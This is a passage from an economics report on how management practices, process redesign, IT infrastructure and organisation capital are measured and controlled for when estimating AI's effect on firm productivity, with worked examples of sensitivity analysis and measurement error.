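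The published regressions also have the gap that Masschelein and Moers describe, because they control for management practices but not for the interactions between those practices and analytics. If well-managed plants get more from analytics and also own more computers or employ more graduates, part of the estimated gain from combining analytics with computers or graduates is due to management.

### How strong would the omitted factor have to be?

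When researchers cannot rule out an omitted factor, they can calculate how strong it would have to be to overturn a result. This is called sensitivity analysis. Emily Oster's 2019 version starts from how much an estimate changes when the researcher adds controls. If the omitted factors are related to adoption about as strongly as the controls are, then approximately:

*adjusted effect = effect with controls − (effect without controls − effect with controls) × (extra variation explained by omitted factors ÷ extra variation explained by controls)*

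In the analytics study, adding the controls reduced the average effect from 2.87% to 1.45% and raised the share of variation in sales that the regression explained from 93.13% to 93.27%. If omitted factors explained another 0.14 percentage points of the variation, the adjusted effect would fall by another 1.42 points, to 0.03%. The average effect is therefore fragile by this standard. However, the calculation may overstate the bias because it treats the whole fall after adding the controls as the removal of bias. Some of that fall may instead reflect the gain from combining analytics with IT and skilled workers.

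Carlos Cinelli and Chad Hazlett proposed a measure in 2020 that also works for an interaction. Their robustness value is the share of the remaining variation that an omitted factor would have to explain, in both the outcome and the supposed cause, to reduce an estimate to zero. In a large sample with a small effect, it is close to the estimate divided by its standard error and then by the square root of the number of observations. For steady-flow production, this gives:

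*(3.06 ÷ 0.94) ÷ √51,000 ≈ 1.4%*

The same calculation gives about 0.9% for education and 0.8% for IT. These figures are rough because the published standard errors account for similarities between plants of the same firm and the formula does not.

The study's added controls together explained about 2% of the variation in sales that the basic regression had left unexplained. To reach 1.4%, an omitted factor would need about two-thirds of their combined strength, and it would also have to be linked to the combination of analytics and steady flow. That is a lot to require of one new factor. But management scores contain error, and the study's IT measure covers computers and data-processing equipment, whereas steady-flow plants also tend to have more sensors and automated machinery. If those machines are what make predictions valuable, the complement to analytics in these plants is automation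 rather than steady flow.

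## Measuring management practices

Researchers need to measure management to hold it constant in a study of AI, but for most of the twentieth century economists had no measure of it. They assumed that management differed between firms and affected productivity, but treated it as unobservable. According to NBER's *Bossonomics?*, Yair Mundlak labelled the lasting productivity differences between firms "unobserved managerial ability". That label covered every permanent feature of a firm that was missing from the data, including those unrelated to its managers.

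### Interviews with factory managers

Bloom and Van Reenen (2007) tried to measure management directly in *Measuring and Explaining Management Practices across Firms and Countries*. In the summer of 2004, their team telephoned managers at 732 medium-sized manufacturers in the United States, Britain, France and Germany, and discussed 18 practices with each for about 50 minutes. A management consultancy had developed the list, which covered shop-floor operations, monitoring, targets and incentives. Interviewers scored each practice from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), and a firm's management score was the average. The project grew into the World Management Survey, which had collected data on more than 10,000 organisations by the time of *Management Practices Across Firms and Countries* (Bloom, Genakos and colleagues, 2012).

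A manager who is asked whether the plant tracks its performance will probably say yes. The interviewers therefore used open questions, such as "Tell me how you track production performance." They then asked which indicators the plant used, how often it measured them, who saw the results, and whether a visitor walking through the factory could tell how well it was performing. They kept asking for examples until they could judge the plant's usual practice. The table shows how three American firms scored on this practice.

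| Score | Standard for the score | What the manager described |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tracking is ad hoc, and the measures do not directly show whether the business is meeting its goals | He asked for reports only when output looked too low. He had last done so eight months earlier, and stopped after a week |
| 3 | The plant formally tracks most key indicators, and senior managers oversee the tracking | Every product had a bar code and the plant tracked indicators throughout production, but nobody told the workers the results |
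| 5 | The plant tracks performance continuously and shares the results with all staff | Screens at every production line showed progress towards the day's target. He met the shop floor each morning, and even put key achievements on the canteen napkins |

Managers did not know that the interviewers were scoring them until the team wrote to tell them. The interviewers, graduate students from business schools, did not know how the firms were performing, because they had only names and contact details and the firms were too small to be well known. This matters because an interviewer who knows that a firm is very profitable may take whatever its manager says as a sign of good management.

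Each interviewer spoke to more than 50 firms on average, so Bloom and Van Reenen could correct for interviewers who scored harshly or generously. They also corrected for the time of the interview. On average, senior managers interviewed on a Friday morning got the highest scores and junior managers interviewed on a Monday afternoon got the lowest.

### Questionnaires from statistical offices

The interviews are long and typically take six or more contacts to arrange, which makes them hard to repeat across tens of thousands of firms. The US Census Bureau therefore adapted the approach into a written questionnaire, the Management and Organizational Practices Survey, which it first ran for 2010. Its management score comes from 16 questions on monitoring, targets and incentives. Answers to each question are scored at even intervals from 0 for the least structured to 1 for the most structured,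 and a plant's score is the average across questions. ONS followed in 2017 with the Management and Expectations Survey.

The Census Bureau's *Methodology* and the ONS bulletin on the 2023 survey give the coverage of the most recent waves shown here.

| | World Management Survey, 2004 | US Census Bureau, 2021 | ONS, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Telephone interview | Compulsory online form | Questionnaire |
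| Sample | 732 firms interviewed | About 53,500 plants approached | 53,433 firms approached |
| Response rate | 54% | 67.6% | 27% |
| Scale | 1 to 5 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Industries | Manufacturing | Manufacturing | Production and services, except agriculture, finance and the public sector |
| Size limits | 50 to 10,000 employees | Leaves out about 187,000 small and medium-sized single-plant companies | At least 10 employees |

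The British response rate, 38.7% in the first survey and 24% in the second, is a weakness. ONS weights the replies so that each industry, region and firm size counts in proportion to its number of firms. But if the worst-run firms in each group are the least likely to reply, the weighted results will still underrepresent them.

Fixed answers also miss some of what an interviewer would notice. One question in the American survey is how often the plant tracked its performance indicators, with answers from "never" to "hourly or more frequently". The firm with bar codes on every product could reasonably choose the top answer and earn full marks on that question, but the interviewer gave it only 3 out of 5 because workers never saw the results. Respondents can also see from the list which answer sounds best.

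Changes in scoring rules can look like changes in management. Some questions let a plant tick several answers. The Census Bureau averaged these answers in 2010, counted only the most structured one in 2015, and went back to averaging in 2021. Suppose a plant ticks the same two answers in 2015 and 2021, one worth 1 and the other a third. Its score on that question drops from 1 to 0.67, and its overall score by about 0.02. Researchers can correct for this by rescoring the original answers, if they have access to them and know that the rule changed.

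### Scores and productivity

*What Drives Differences in Management Practices?* (Bloom, Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 2019) linked the American surveys for 2010 and 2015 to official records of each plant's output, workers, machinery and materials. Each survey received usable replies from about 35,000 plants. The average management score was 0.615, with a standard deviation of 0.172.

| Comparison | Slope of log output per worker on the score | Extra output per worker for one standard deviation |
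|---|---|---|
| All plants, no controls for inputs or industry | 1.351 | 26% |
| Plants in the same industry with similar inputs and education | 0.209 | 3.7% |
| The same plant in 2010 and 2015 | 0.079 | 1.4% |
| Plants of the same firm in the same year | 0.074 | 1.3% |

The last three rows all control for machinery, materials, plant size and the share of staff with degrees, so they are closer to comparisons of TFP than of labour productivity. In the last row, the plants also share an owner and a chief executive. Better-managed plants were still more productive, so the score seems to measure something about the plant itself. Plants that scored one standard deviation higher were also 3.1 percentage points less likely to close within five years. The average closure rate over that period was 11.8%.

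Bloom and colleagues do not interpret these slopes as causal. A plant may adopt routines because it is growing, for example. They do, however, cite an experiment in Indian factories that found large gains from better management.

They also compared management with other explanations for the gap in labour productivity between firms at the 90th and 10th percentiles. Considered separately, management scores accounted for 22% of the gap, R&D for 22%, skills for 16% and IT for 12%. The unrounded figures add up to 71%, but the four factors together accounted for only 44%, because firms that have more of one tend to have more of the others. This overlap reduced the coefficient on IT by about a quarter, from 0.062 when IT was the only factor in the regression to 0.047 when the regression also included management, R&D and skills.

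Management practices vary among the plants of a large company. Among firms with at least two plants in the survey, Bloom and colleagues attributed 58% of the variation in management to differences between firms and 42% to differences between plants of the same firm, after removing measurement error. The parent firm accounted for about 90% of the variation in firms with two plants, but only about 35% in those with 150 or more. Much of the variation within firms arises because their plants operate in different industries and places, and excluding that part lowers the within-firm share from 42% to 19%.

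Differences in management practices between a company's sites are a problem for studies that link its AI use to a single management score. A manager at headquarters may describe the routines there accurately, while the company uses most of its AI at a site that runs quite differently.

### Two answers from the same plant

An administrative mistake let Bloom and colleagues measure the error in the scores. In the survey for 2010, the Census Bureau sent reminders to some plants that had already replied. At about 500 of them, a second person then filled in the form, so the researchers had two sets of answers, for example one from the plant manager and one from the financial controller.

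The two respondents' scores had a correlation of only about 0.55. If their errors are independent, about 55% of the variation in scores reflects real differences in management (the score's reliability), and about 45% is error. The error did not seem to depend on the plant's size or productivity, so it looks like random noise.

Telephone interviews may be more reliable. Bloom and Van Reenen's team interviewed 64 firms twice, with a different interviewer and manager each time. The second manager usually worked at another plant. The two scores had a correlation of 0.734, and Bloom and Van Reenen attributed 25% of the variation in scores to measurement error. Some of that 25% may be real differences between plants. The 2019 article cites an error share of 49% for these earlier interviews, but 25% fits the published correlation much better.

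Random error in management scores makes management look less important than it is, because it mixes well-run and badly run plants at every score. Bloom and colleagues corrected for this at the 500 plants by using one person's answers as an instrumental variable for the other's. The correction raised the slope for output per worker, without controls, from 1.094 to 2.344.

As with counts of computers, errors matter more for changes over time, because management itself changes slowly. Suppose true management in 2010 and 2015 has a correlation of 0.8, and each score has a reliability of 0.55. Then:

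*reliability of the change = (0.55 × 0.2) ÷ (0.55 × 0.2 + 0.45) ≈ 0.20*

About four-fifths of the variation in recorded changes would be error, so the within-plant slope of 0.079 could be several times too small. A study of AI with firm fixed effects has the same problem if it uses management scores to control for changes in management. The scores would remove little of the influence of a capable manager who arrived between surveys.

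### What a noisy control leaves behind

If a management score contains error, AI users and non-users with the same score are not equally well managed. Some firms with a score of 0.6 are better managed than the score indicates, and some are worse. If good management leads to AI adoption, the better-managed firms are more likely to use AI.

Let *r* be the score's reliability and *c* the correlation between AI use and true management. If the error is random and management is the only omitted factor, then:

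*share of the bias that remains = (1 − r) ÷ (1 − r × c²)*

Controlling for the management score removes all of the bias if the score is perfect (*r* = 1) and none if it is pure noise (*r* = 0). With *r* = 0.5 and a correlation of *c* = 0.3 between management and AI use, about 52% of the bias remains (0.5 ÷ 0.955). A stronger correlation makes the control less effective, because AI use then predicts more of the variation in management that the noisy score misses.

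| Measure of management | Reliability | Bias remaining if c = 0.3 | Bias remaining if c = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One written form | 0.55 | 47% | 56% |
| Average of two people's forms | 0.71 | 31% | 39% |
| One telephone interview | 0.75 | 27% | 34% |

In British data, AI users' higher management scores imply a head start of about 5 log points in turnover per worker over all other firms, before any correction for measurement error. If British scores are as noisy as American ones, the corrected head start is about 9 points. The implied correlation between AI use and true management is only about 0.15, so controlling for the score would remove about 5 points of the bias and leave about 4, or 46%.

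A researcher who controlled for the British score and still found a 4-point lead for AI users therefore could not safely credit that lead to AI. The 9-point figure is uncertain because it is calculated as if management caused the entire relationship between management scores and turnover.

Researchers can correct for measurement error in a management score if they know the score's reliability, or if a second person at each firm answers the same questions. Repeated surveys are a partial substitute, but only about 1,200 British firms answered all three waves, and averaging a firm's scores over several years treats real changes in management as error.

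The formula fails if the error is related to AI use. The American form for 2021 asked about AI as well as management, so a respondent who picked the most modern-sounding answers throughout would have overstated both. The answers may also depend on who fills in the form. For a conference in May 2026, ONS analysed how answers vary with the respondent's occupation.

### What the scores leave out

Management scores mostly count formal routines rather than measure judgement, so a factory that reviews the wrong indicators every hour can score as highly as one that reviews the right ones. Bloom and Van Reenen acknowledge that their interviews did not cover strategy, such as pricing or acquisitions, but argue that firms that do well on one of the 18 practices tend to do well on the others, so the score should stand in for management as a whole. This inference is reasonable for practices similar to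 those 18 but weaker for strategic decisions.

The part of management that these scores don't measure could be important for AI. Managers have to decide which work to give to an AI system, which supplier to trust, and when to abandon a failing project. Two firms with identical routines could differ greatly in how well they make these decisions, and controlling for their scores would not remove the difference.

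The best routines may also depend on what a firm does. Bloom and Van Reenen suggest that elaborate staff appraisals are worth less where workers are unskilled and have similar abilities. Bloom and colleagues estimated the slope of productivity on management scores separately for 86 manufacturing industries. They found that it was positive in all of them but varied more than chance would explain. It was steeper in industries with a lot of R&D and patents, which is some evidence against the worry that formal routines stifle creativity.

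That result doesn't fully answer the objection. To avoid exaggerating the differences, the statistical method pulls each industry's estimate towards the average, which could hide a few industries where the routines do not help. An industry average is also weak evidence that the same routines suit both a mass producer and a competitor that makes custom parts. A regression that gives management a single slope will correct too much for some of these firms and too little for others.

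The surveys also have gaps in coverage. The American survey leaves out offices, shops and hospitals. The British one includes private services but not banks or insurers, so the insurer with the claims queue would appear in neither. *Public Sector Management Practices Survey Pilot, 2023* (Daniel, Dey-Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) describes an ONS attempt to extend the method to public bodies. Firms with fewer than 10 employees are still not covered. In Britain, average scores rise from 0.51 among firms with 10 to 19 employees to 0.68 among those with more than 250, so the survey's results may not apply to these smaller firms.

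The surveys are also infrequent. The Census Bureau's *About the Survey* says the American survey runs about every five years if there is funding. *Management Practices and the Adoption of Technology and Artificial Intelligence* (Nasir and Schnabel, 2025) reported that ONS was planning a fourth wave of its survey and still exploring how to pay for it. Researchers may therefore have to use an old score, which does not reflect any managers who have arrived since.

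### Asking workers instead

Another criticism is that managers' answers miss much of what makes a workplace function. FM Business Daily's *Good work, wellbeing and productivity* (2025) argues that standard measures leave out the quality of relationships at work, whether the culture gives staff any power, and whether they feel they are learning. These could affect AI's results, since employees who distrust their managers may hide what they use AI for or avoid it. A high score does not simply mean that managers push people harder, since Bloom and Van Reenen found that firms with higher scores offered more generous childcare subsidies and had better indicators of work-life balance, although this information came from employers.

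Workers can report on these things directly. The 2026 survey by Bick and colleagues asked them about personnel practices, but it compared individual workers and did not build a score for each firm from many employees' answers. A survey that did so could be much more reliable than a manager's form. If one worker's answers have a reliability of only 0.3 and errors are independent, then the average of ten workers has:

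*reliability = (10 × 0.3) ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.3) ≈ 0.81*

Averaging colleagues' answers would not remove errors they share. A pay freeze in the month of the survey might lead all ten to describe their managers more harshly, and comparing their answers would not reveal the error because the answers would agree.

Researchers could measure management practices more cheaply by using a language model to score job advertisements and employees' online reviews for signs of targets, training or promotion on merit, including at firms that never answer surveys. However, firms with large personnel departments write more polished advertisements, and people with grievances may be more likely to post reviews. Before using the scores as controls, researchers would need to compare them with interviews at the same firms and check that the errors were no larger among firms that use AI than among other firms.

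## Measuring process redesign, IT infrastructure and organisation capital

Economists know roughly how much error a management score contains because two people at the same plant have sometimes answered the same questions. They have few such checks for process redesign, IT infrastructure or organisation capital, and often rely on data collected for another purpose. Random error in these measures leaves part of the omitted-variable bias in place, as it does with management. Errors correlated with AI use can be worse, because they can bias the estimate of AI's effect in either direction.

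### Process redesign

Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt asked large American firms about self-managing teams, employee involvement groups, and whether workers or managers decided the pace and method of work. They combined the answers into an index. An index like this describes a firm's organisation at the time of the survey, but not whether the firm redesigned anything, since a company that has used teams for thirty years can get the same score as one that introduced them last month.

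The timing of a redesign matters more for the second view than for the third. An economist who wants to measure the output a firm gave up during a redesign has to know when the redesign happened. If AI is worth more where claims handlers can settle claims themselves, it makes little difference when they got that authority.

The questions are also very general. The insurer with the signature rule could have teams in every department and still send every claim to a manager. It would score highly without making the one change required for its use of AI. Measurement errors like this make redesign look less important than it is.

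Questions about production design, such as those on steady-flow production in the study of predictive analytics, are more concrete. Plants rarely change their basic design, so an old answer is usually still correct, but for the same reason the answers provide almost no information about redesign as an event. The questions also have no obvious equivalent for offices.

The most direct way to measure process redesign is to ask firms whether they changed their workflows. The US Census Bureau began asking its second set of detailed questions on AI in November 2025. These cover training, workflow adjustments and new technology investments (Grundy and Breaux, 2026, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*). Bonney and colleagues found that firms with more of this "operational investment" reported better commercial performance and were more likely to report that AI had reduced employment.

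The wording of such questions limits what researchers can learn from them. One Census Bureau questionnaire asked what changes a business had made in the last six months "to integrate and use Artificial Intelligence", and one option was "developed new workflows". A firm could tick that box whether it had written a new email template or abolished invoices, so the answer doesn't distinguish small changes from large ones. The question also leaves out firms that redesigned their work without AI, so researchers would have no data on firms with redesign only, one of the four groups they need for the performance test of complements.

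The six-month window causes a different problem. The insurer in the J-curve example would report its redesign while the work was holding down measured output, but not once the new process was producing gains. In data on many such firms, redesign would seem to reduce productivity.

Bonney and colleagues found the opposite, which could mean that the gains arrive quickly or that successful firms have more money to invest. Hindsight could also explain the finding, because managers answer after they have seen the results. Suppose 100 firms use AI and 50 of them do well. In both the successful and unsuccessful groups, 25 firms changed their workflows, so the changes made no difference. All 25 successful firms that made changes report a redesign, but only 15 of the 25 unsuccessful ones do, because the other 10 remember the changes as a few months of disruption. Of the 40 firms that report a redesign,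 25 (63%) did well, compared with 25 of the other 60 (42%), so hindsight alone produces a gap of 21 percentage points.

Software records could avoid this. Programs that handle claims or orders often log each step with a case number, the action taken and the time. From these logs, a researcher could calculate how many claims went to a manager for signature each month and how long they waited there, which would show when a redesign happened and how extensive it was.

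However, logs leave out conversations and anything else done outside the software. Firms that still work on paper have no logs, so a study based on logs would mostly cover firms with good IT. If a firm replaces its claims software when it adopts AI, the new program may divide the same work into different steps, which would look like a redesign in the logs.

Process redesign is the least well measured of the three factors, largely because it takes a different form in each firm. Computers and dollars of spending are roughly comparable across firms, but removing a required signature may transform one insurer and make no difference to another. A standard questionnaire has to describe redesign in general terms, so managers must judge whether their own changes count.

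### IT infrastructure

For a long time, economists measured firms' IT mainly from inventories of equipment, such as the telephone survey of sites that Brynjolfsson and Hitt used. Tambe, Hitt and colleagues (2020), in *Digital Capital and Superstar Firms*, cite an estimate that errors may account for 30 to 40% of the variation in these data. The survey also tended to miss computers that departments bought without telling the IT staff, and its figures became much less consistent after the 1990s.

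If AI users have better IT than other firms, errors like these make the estimate of AI's effect too high.

An inventory of owned equipment also leaves out cloud computing. A firm that rents all its computing may own only laptops and so appear to have hardly any IT. Since nearly all British AI users also use cloud services, a study that controls only for owned equipment would include much of the cloud's contribution in its estimate of AI's effect.

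Renting also changes measured productivity, in the opposite direction. Suppose two insurers each have 100 workers and £10 million of value added before computing costs. One owns its servers, which cost £500,000 a year in wear and interest. The other rents the same capacity for £500,000 a year. Statisticians subtract rent when they calculate value added, but not the cost of owned equipment, so value added per worker is £100,000 at the first insurer and £95,000 at the second. This 5% gap is as large as many estimates of AI's effect. Turnover per worker avoids the problem because it subtracts neither cost. TFP largely avoids it too, provided the researcher's figure for capital includes the servers. Researchers therefore need separate data on what a firm owns and what it rents.

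Data on software investment have a similar gap. Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2025), in *Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence*, use hypothetical cases to show how the US national accounts treat AI. If a telephone company pays $100 for a customer service program with AI built in, the accounts record $100 of investment. If it develops the program itself, with $50 of research and $50 of programming, they also record $100. But if a software company pays $25 to use an AI code generator for three months, the accounts treat the $25 as spending on an input that is used up, like electricity, and record no investment.

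A firm could renew such a licence for ten years without the accounts ever recording an AI asset. Highfill and colleagues point out that even when AI counts as investment, the accounts do not separate it from other software. A researcher who measured AI by software investment would tend to find the firms that build or buy their own systems, and would classify many firms that rent AI as non-users. If the renters also gain from AI, comparing these two groups would understate its effect.

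The Foundation for American Innovation has proposed adding a question on AI spending to a Census Bureau survey. The question would cover subscriptions, cloud services and systems that firms develop themselves, so it would capture most rented AI but not the use of free or personal accounts. Bonney and colleagues found that workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, while a smaller share of firms used it in a business function, so some of the workers' use probably never appears in firms' spending.

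Cloud spending is also a problematic control because it often includes the cost of running AI. Controlling for it after adoption could therefore remove some of AI's effect from the estimate.

National accounts also miss much of the data and software that firms prepare for AI. Brookings notes, for example, that they often treat the cost of curating a firm's own datasets as a running cost. The 2025 edition of the United Nations guidelines for national accounts lists data alongside software as a digital asset, but the US accounts still follow the 2008 edition, which does not count data that firms produce for their own use.

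### Counting IT staff

Tambe and colleagues instead used employment histories from LinkedIn to estimate how many IT workers each listed American firm employed in each year up to 2016. They adjusted for differences in LinkedIn use across occupations and over time. The average firm in one of their samples had just over 3,000 IT employees in 2005, about 5% of its workforce.

A major advantage of job histories is that they cover earlier years. A researcher studying a firm that adopted AI in 2023 can find out how many IT staff it had in 2018, even if nobody surveyed it then. Staff counts also include people who build new systems on old computers, whose work an equipment inventory would miss. When Tambe and colleagues used both measures to explain firms' market value, the staff count appeared to be more precise.

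The method assumes that each dollar of IT capital needs the same amount of IT labour. In earlier data, the correlation between IT capital and IT labour was only 0.56. AI may weaken the link further, because a firm whose AI system writes much of its code can run more software with fewer programmers, and the method would wrongly show its IT capital shrinking.

Outsourcing is another source of error. Tambe and colleagues report that it made up about 10 to 15% of IT budgets, and that including it in an earlier study barely changed the estimated value of IT staff. This suggests the error was small in the years they studied, but it may be larger for generative AI, which many firms use only through a supplier's servers. A count of IT staff based on job titles may also include specialists hired to work on AI, in which case controlling for that count would remove part of AI's effect from the estimate.

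### Organisation capital from company accounts

In *The Value and Ownership of Intangible Capital*, Eisfeldt and Papanikolaou describe organisation capital as partly specific to the firm and partly embodied in key people such as managers and engineers. They cite an estimate that it makes up about 30% of all intangible assets in the United States. It does not appear on a firm's balance sheet.

Researchers therefore build the stock themselves from selling, general and administrative spending, the running costs that a firm does not assign directly to producing its goods. They assume that a fixed share of this spending is investment and that the stock loses a fixed share of its value every year:

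*stock this year = last year's stock × (1 − depreciation rate) + investment share × this year's spending*

Suppose an insurer has long spent £100 million a year, 30% of that spending is investment, and the stock depreciates by 20% a year. Its stock stays at £150 million, because the £30 million it adds each year replaces the £30 million it loses. The insurer now spends an extra £40 million a year for two years.

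| Year | Spending (£m) | Left from last year (£m) | Added (£m) | Stock (£m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 120 | 30 | 150 |
| 1 | 140 | 120 | 42 | 162 |
| 2 | 140 | 130 | 42 | 172 |
| 3 | 100 | 137 | 30 | 167 |

The extra £80 million adds £24 million to the measured stock of organisation capital before depreciation, whatever the insurer spent it on. The calculation understates investment by £56 million if all the money went on retraining staff for a new claims process, and overstates it by £24 million if the money went on a lawsuit. An insurer with a needlessly expensive head office would also appear to have a lot of organisation capital.

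The result depends heavily on the two assumed rates. *Measuring Intangible Capital with Market Prices* (Ewens, Peters and Wang, 2019) reports that researchers have counted anything from 20% to all of this spending as investment. With the rates that different studies have used, an insurer that spends £100 million every year could have a stock of £100 million or £667 million. The popular figure of 30% came from data on six pharmaceutical firms in 2006.

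Ewens and colleagues estimated the share from the prices that buyers paid for whole companies. When one listed American firm buys another, the buyer must divide the price in its accounts between the target's physical assets and everything else. The researchers collected these figures for about 1,500 takeovers, subtracted gains that seemed to come from the merger itself, and added 479 failed companies so that the sample was not limited to firms worth buying. They then estimated what share of companies' past spending best explained the prices of their intangible assets. The share averaged 27% and ranged from 19% in consumer industries to 49% in healthcare.

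Using 30% everywhere would therefore overstate organisation capital at consumer firms and understate it at healthcare firms. Taking the logarithm of the stock and comparing firms within the same industry removes this error, because the error changes every firm's stock within an industry by the same proportion. Differences between firms in the same industry remain, and these matter most in a study of AI.

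Much of this spending also has little to do with routines or know-how. Of the $12.5 billion that Coca-Cola reported for 2017, $4 billion went to advertising, which Ewens and colleagues count as organisational investment because it builds the brand. A strong brand may raise sales, but it is unlikely to help the company reorganise its work around AI. Among 250 American firms, those with more organisation capital relative to their assets tended to have higher management scores, though the relationship was only borderline significant.

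Adopting AI can also raise measured organisation capital even if the firm's organisation stays the same, because administrative spending can include subscriptions to AI tools and the cost of training staff to use them. The study of ChatGPT Enterprise customers avoided this by using spending accumulated by 2021.

### Digital capital, readiness and flatness

Tambe and colleagues built a narrower stock, which they call digital capital, from the hidden assets that accompany IT. They first estimated how much of each firm's market value went with its IT staff. That value can rise because the firm has more digital capital or because investors will pay more for what it already has, so they then separated the quantity from the price with two equations:

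*value = price × quantity*

*price = 1 + adjustment cost × growth of the quantity since last year*

The second equation assumes that firms build more digital capital when investors value it above its cost, and that building it quickly is expensive. Suppose a firm had 100 units last year, investors now value its digital capital at 130, and the adjustment cost is 3, the figure in the researchers' main estimates. Both equations hold if the quantity has risen to about 107 and the price to about 1.21. Most of the increase in value then comes from the higher price. Halving the adjustment cost gives a quantity of about 111.

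This separation matters most when share prices swing. At the height of the dot-com boom, the average firm's digital capital was worth about $5 billion, and within a few years it was worth half that. Tambe and colleagues attribute much of the swing to price. However, the calculation needs a long, unbroken data series, and their main sample contained only the 277 firms that were present in every year from 1987 to 2016. It also relies on investors' judgement. If investors bid up a firm because it has announced an AI project, the estimated quantity of digital capital may partly reflect their enthusiasm, and controlling for that quantity would hide part of AI's effect.

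Some recent measures assess how well a firm's circumstances suit AI. Zeng, Wang and Sun (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Domain AI Readiness, and Firm Productivity*, used Chinese patents to measure how far AI had spread into each field of technology. Patent offices label each patent with one or more technical classes. Zeng and colleagues scored each class from 0 to 1 based on how often it appeared on the same patent as an AI class. A firm's readiness is the average score of its own patents. If 60% of them are in a class that scores 0.9 and 40% are in one that scores 0.2, the firm's readiness is 0.62.

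Among more than 3,000 listed Chinese firms, AI capability was associated with higher productivity in technology fields with high readiness than in those with low readiness. But the readiness score measures opportunity more than IT infrastructure. It describes a field of technology, so two firms with similar patents get similar scores even if one has well-organised data and the other keeps its records on paper.

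Wang, Feng and Sun (2025), in *AI Spillover is Different*, used job titles from a database of 460 million job records to measure how flat firms were. They sorted titles into 12 levels, such as director, manager and supervisor, and divided each firm's number of employees by its number of levels. They found that firms gained more from hiring AI workers who came from flatter firms.

This measure depends too much on firm size. A corporation with 24,000 employees and all 12 levels scores 2,000, while a start-up with 30 employees and three levels scores 10. Wang and colleagues reason that if two firms have the same number of employees, the one with fewer levels is flatter, but the ratio of employees to levels does not hold the number of employees constant. Unless the regression controls for size, the result could mean that AI workers from large firms are more valuable. Titles are also a poor guide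 to authority, since a firm can give many of its staff the title "lead" without letting them make decisions.

### Which measures can predate AI?

A control measured before adoption is usually best. The table shows which measures allow this, along with their main weaknesses.

| Measure | Source | Coverage | Main weakness | Available from before adoption? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teamwork and decision rights | Survey of managers | Mainly large firms | General questions, often asked only once | Only if an earlier survey exists |
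| Production design | Survey of plants | Manufacturing | Does not show smaller redesigns | Yes |
| Workflow changes for AI | Census Bureau survey | US employers | Hindsight, and no data on redesign without AI | No |
| Logs of work steps | Firms' own software | Firms that keep and share logs | Misses work outside the software | Yes, if the firm kept old logs |
| Equipment inventory | Telephone survey | Large US firms, mostly before 2000 | Leaves out rented computing | Yes, for older technology |
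| Software investment | Accounts and spending surveys | Varies by country | Leaves out short licences | Yes |
| Cloud spending | Bills and spending surveys | Firms that report it separately | May include the cost of AI | Yes |
| IT staff | Online job histories | Listed US firms | Misses outsourced work, may include AI specialists | Yes, even years later |
| Organisation capital | Administrative spending | Listed firms | Counts waste and advertising as investment | Yes |
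| Digital capital | IT staff and share prices | Long-lived listed US firms | Depends on investors' expectations | Yes |
| Readiness for AI | Patents | Listed Chinese firms | Describes the field more than the firm | Yes |
| Flat structure | Job titles | About 16,000 US firms | Depends heavily on firm size | Yes |

Even a measure from before adoption can reflect AI if the firm was already preparing for it. An insurer that decides in 2022 to buy an AI system in 2024 may hire data engineers in 2023, so the size of its IT staff in 2023 partly reflects that decision. Using the 2021 count avoids this problem but misses any improvement in IT during 2022 that was unrelated to AI and may have made adoption more likely. Researchers can try several earlier dates and see whether the estimate changes. They can rarely do this for process redesign, because few firms have a dated record of how they worked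 before AI.

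## AI and productivity in American factories

Studies of AI and productivity usually measure management or IT infrastructure, seldom both, and they rarely record how a firm organises its work. McElheran and colleagues had data on all three for American factories. They worked with the Census Bureau to add questions about AI to its 2021 management survey, then linked the answers to official records of each plant's output, workers, machinery and computer spending. They could therefore see how the estimated effect of AI changed as they added the factors that most other studies leave out.

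### The plants and their AI

The sample included roughly 28,500 plants, which on average employed 172 people, were almost 29 years old and made a profit of about $11 million. The survey asked about AI use in six business functions, including production scheduling, quality control, equipment maintenance and sales forecasting, and separately about specific technologies, such as machine vision and AI-enabled robots. A manager who has bought forecasting software may know that it contains AI without knowing what kind, so either set of questions alone would have missed some use. Fewer than a quarter of American plants used any AI, and on average only 8% of a plant's production relied on it.

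The answers describe AI in 2021, before today's language models, and cover uses such as cameras that look for defects and programs that predict when a machine will fail. These systems have to work with the machinery on a production line, so installing them probably disrupts a plant more than giving its office staff a chatbot would. The study is better evidence of how omitted factors distort an estimate than of what current AI does for a firm.

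McElheran and colleagues combined the answers into an index and reported effects for a difference of one standard deviation in that index. Because so many plants used no AI, the gap between an average user and a non-user differs from this and could be as large as 2.4 standard deviations.

### What each control does

The table shows the results of one regression as the researchers add controls. The outcome is the logarithm of value added, so a coefficient of 0.097 means that a plant with one standard deviation more AI had about 10% more value added. The last column gives the coefficient on descriptive analytics (dashboards, summary statistics and similar tools) from the same regressions.

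| Controls added at each step | Coefficient on AI | Coefficient on descriptive analytics |
|---|---|---|
| Other analytics software only | 0.097 | 0.559 |
| IT capital and cloud spending | 0.078 | 0.451 |
| Employment, industry, energy use, and whether the firm has several plants | 0.006 | 0.077 |
| Management, education, union membership, production design, and whether headquarters is on site | −0.004 | 0.031 |
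| Plant age | −0.003 | 0.032 |
| Capital stock | −0.013 | 0.015 |

About two-thirds of the 11-point fall comes at the third step, when employment enters the regression. Without employment, value added mostly measures how big a plant is, since a factory with 400 workers produces more than one with 100, however well or badly either is run. With employment held constant, the regression compares plants with the same number of workers, and the coefficient describes labour productivity. Adding employment therefore changes what the coefficient measures more than it removes bias. In an earlier version of the paper, McElheran and colleagues attribute the drop to employment, although industry and the other controls in that row were added at the same time.

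The relevant comparison starts at the third row, after which the coefficient falls by about 2 log points, from 0.006 to −0.013. Half of the drop comes with a group of controls that includes management, education and production design, and half with capital stock. The drop is modest, but its direction supports the first view, since leaving these factors out makes AI look better than it is. The standard errors are about 0.7 log points, so only the last coefficient is statistically distinguishable from zero, and only just. It is consistent with anything from almost no effect to a loss of 2.7%.

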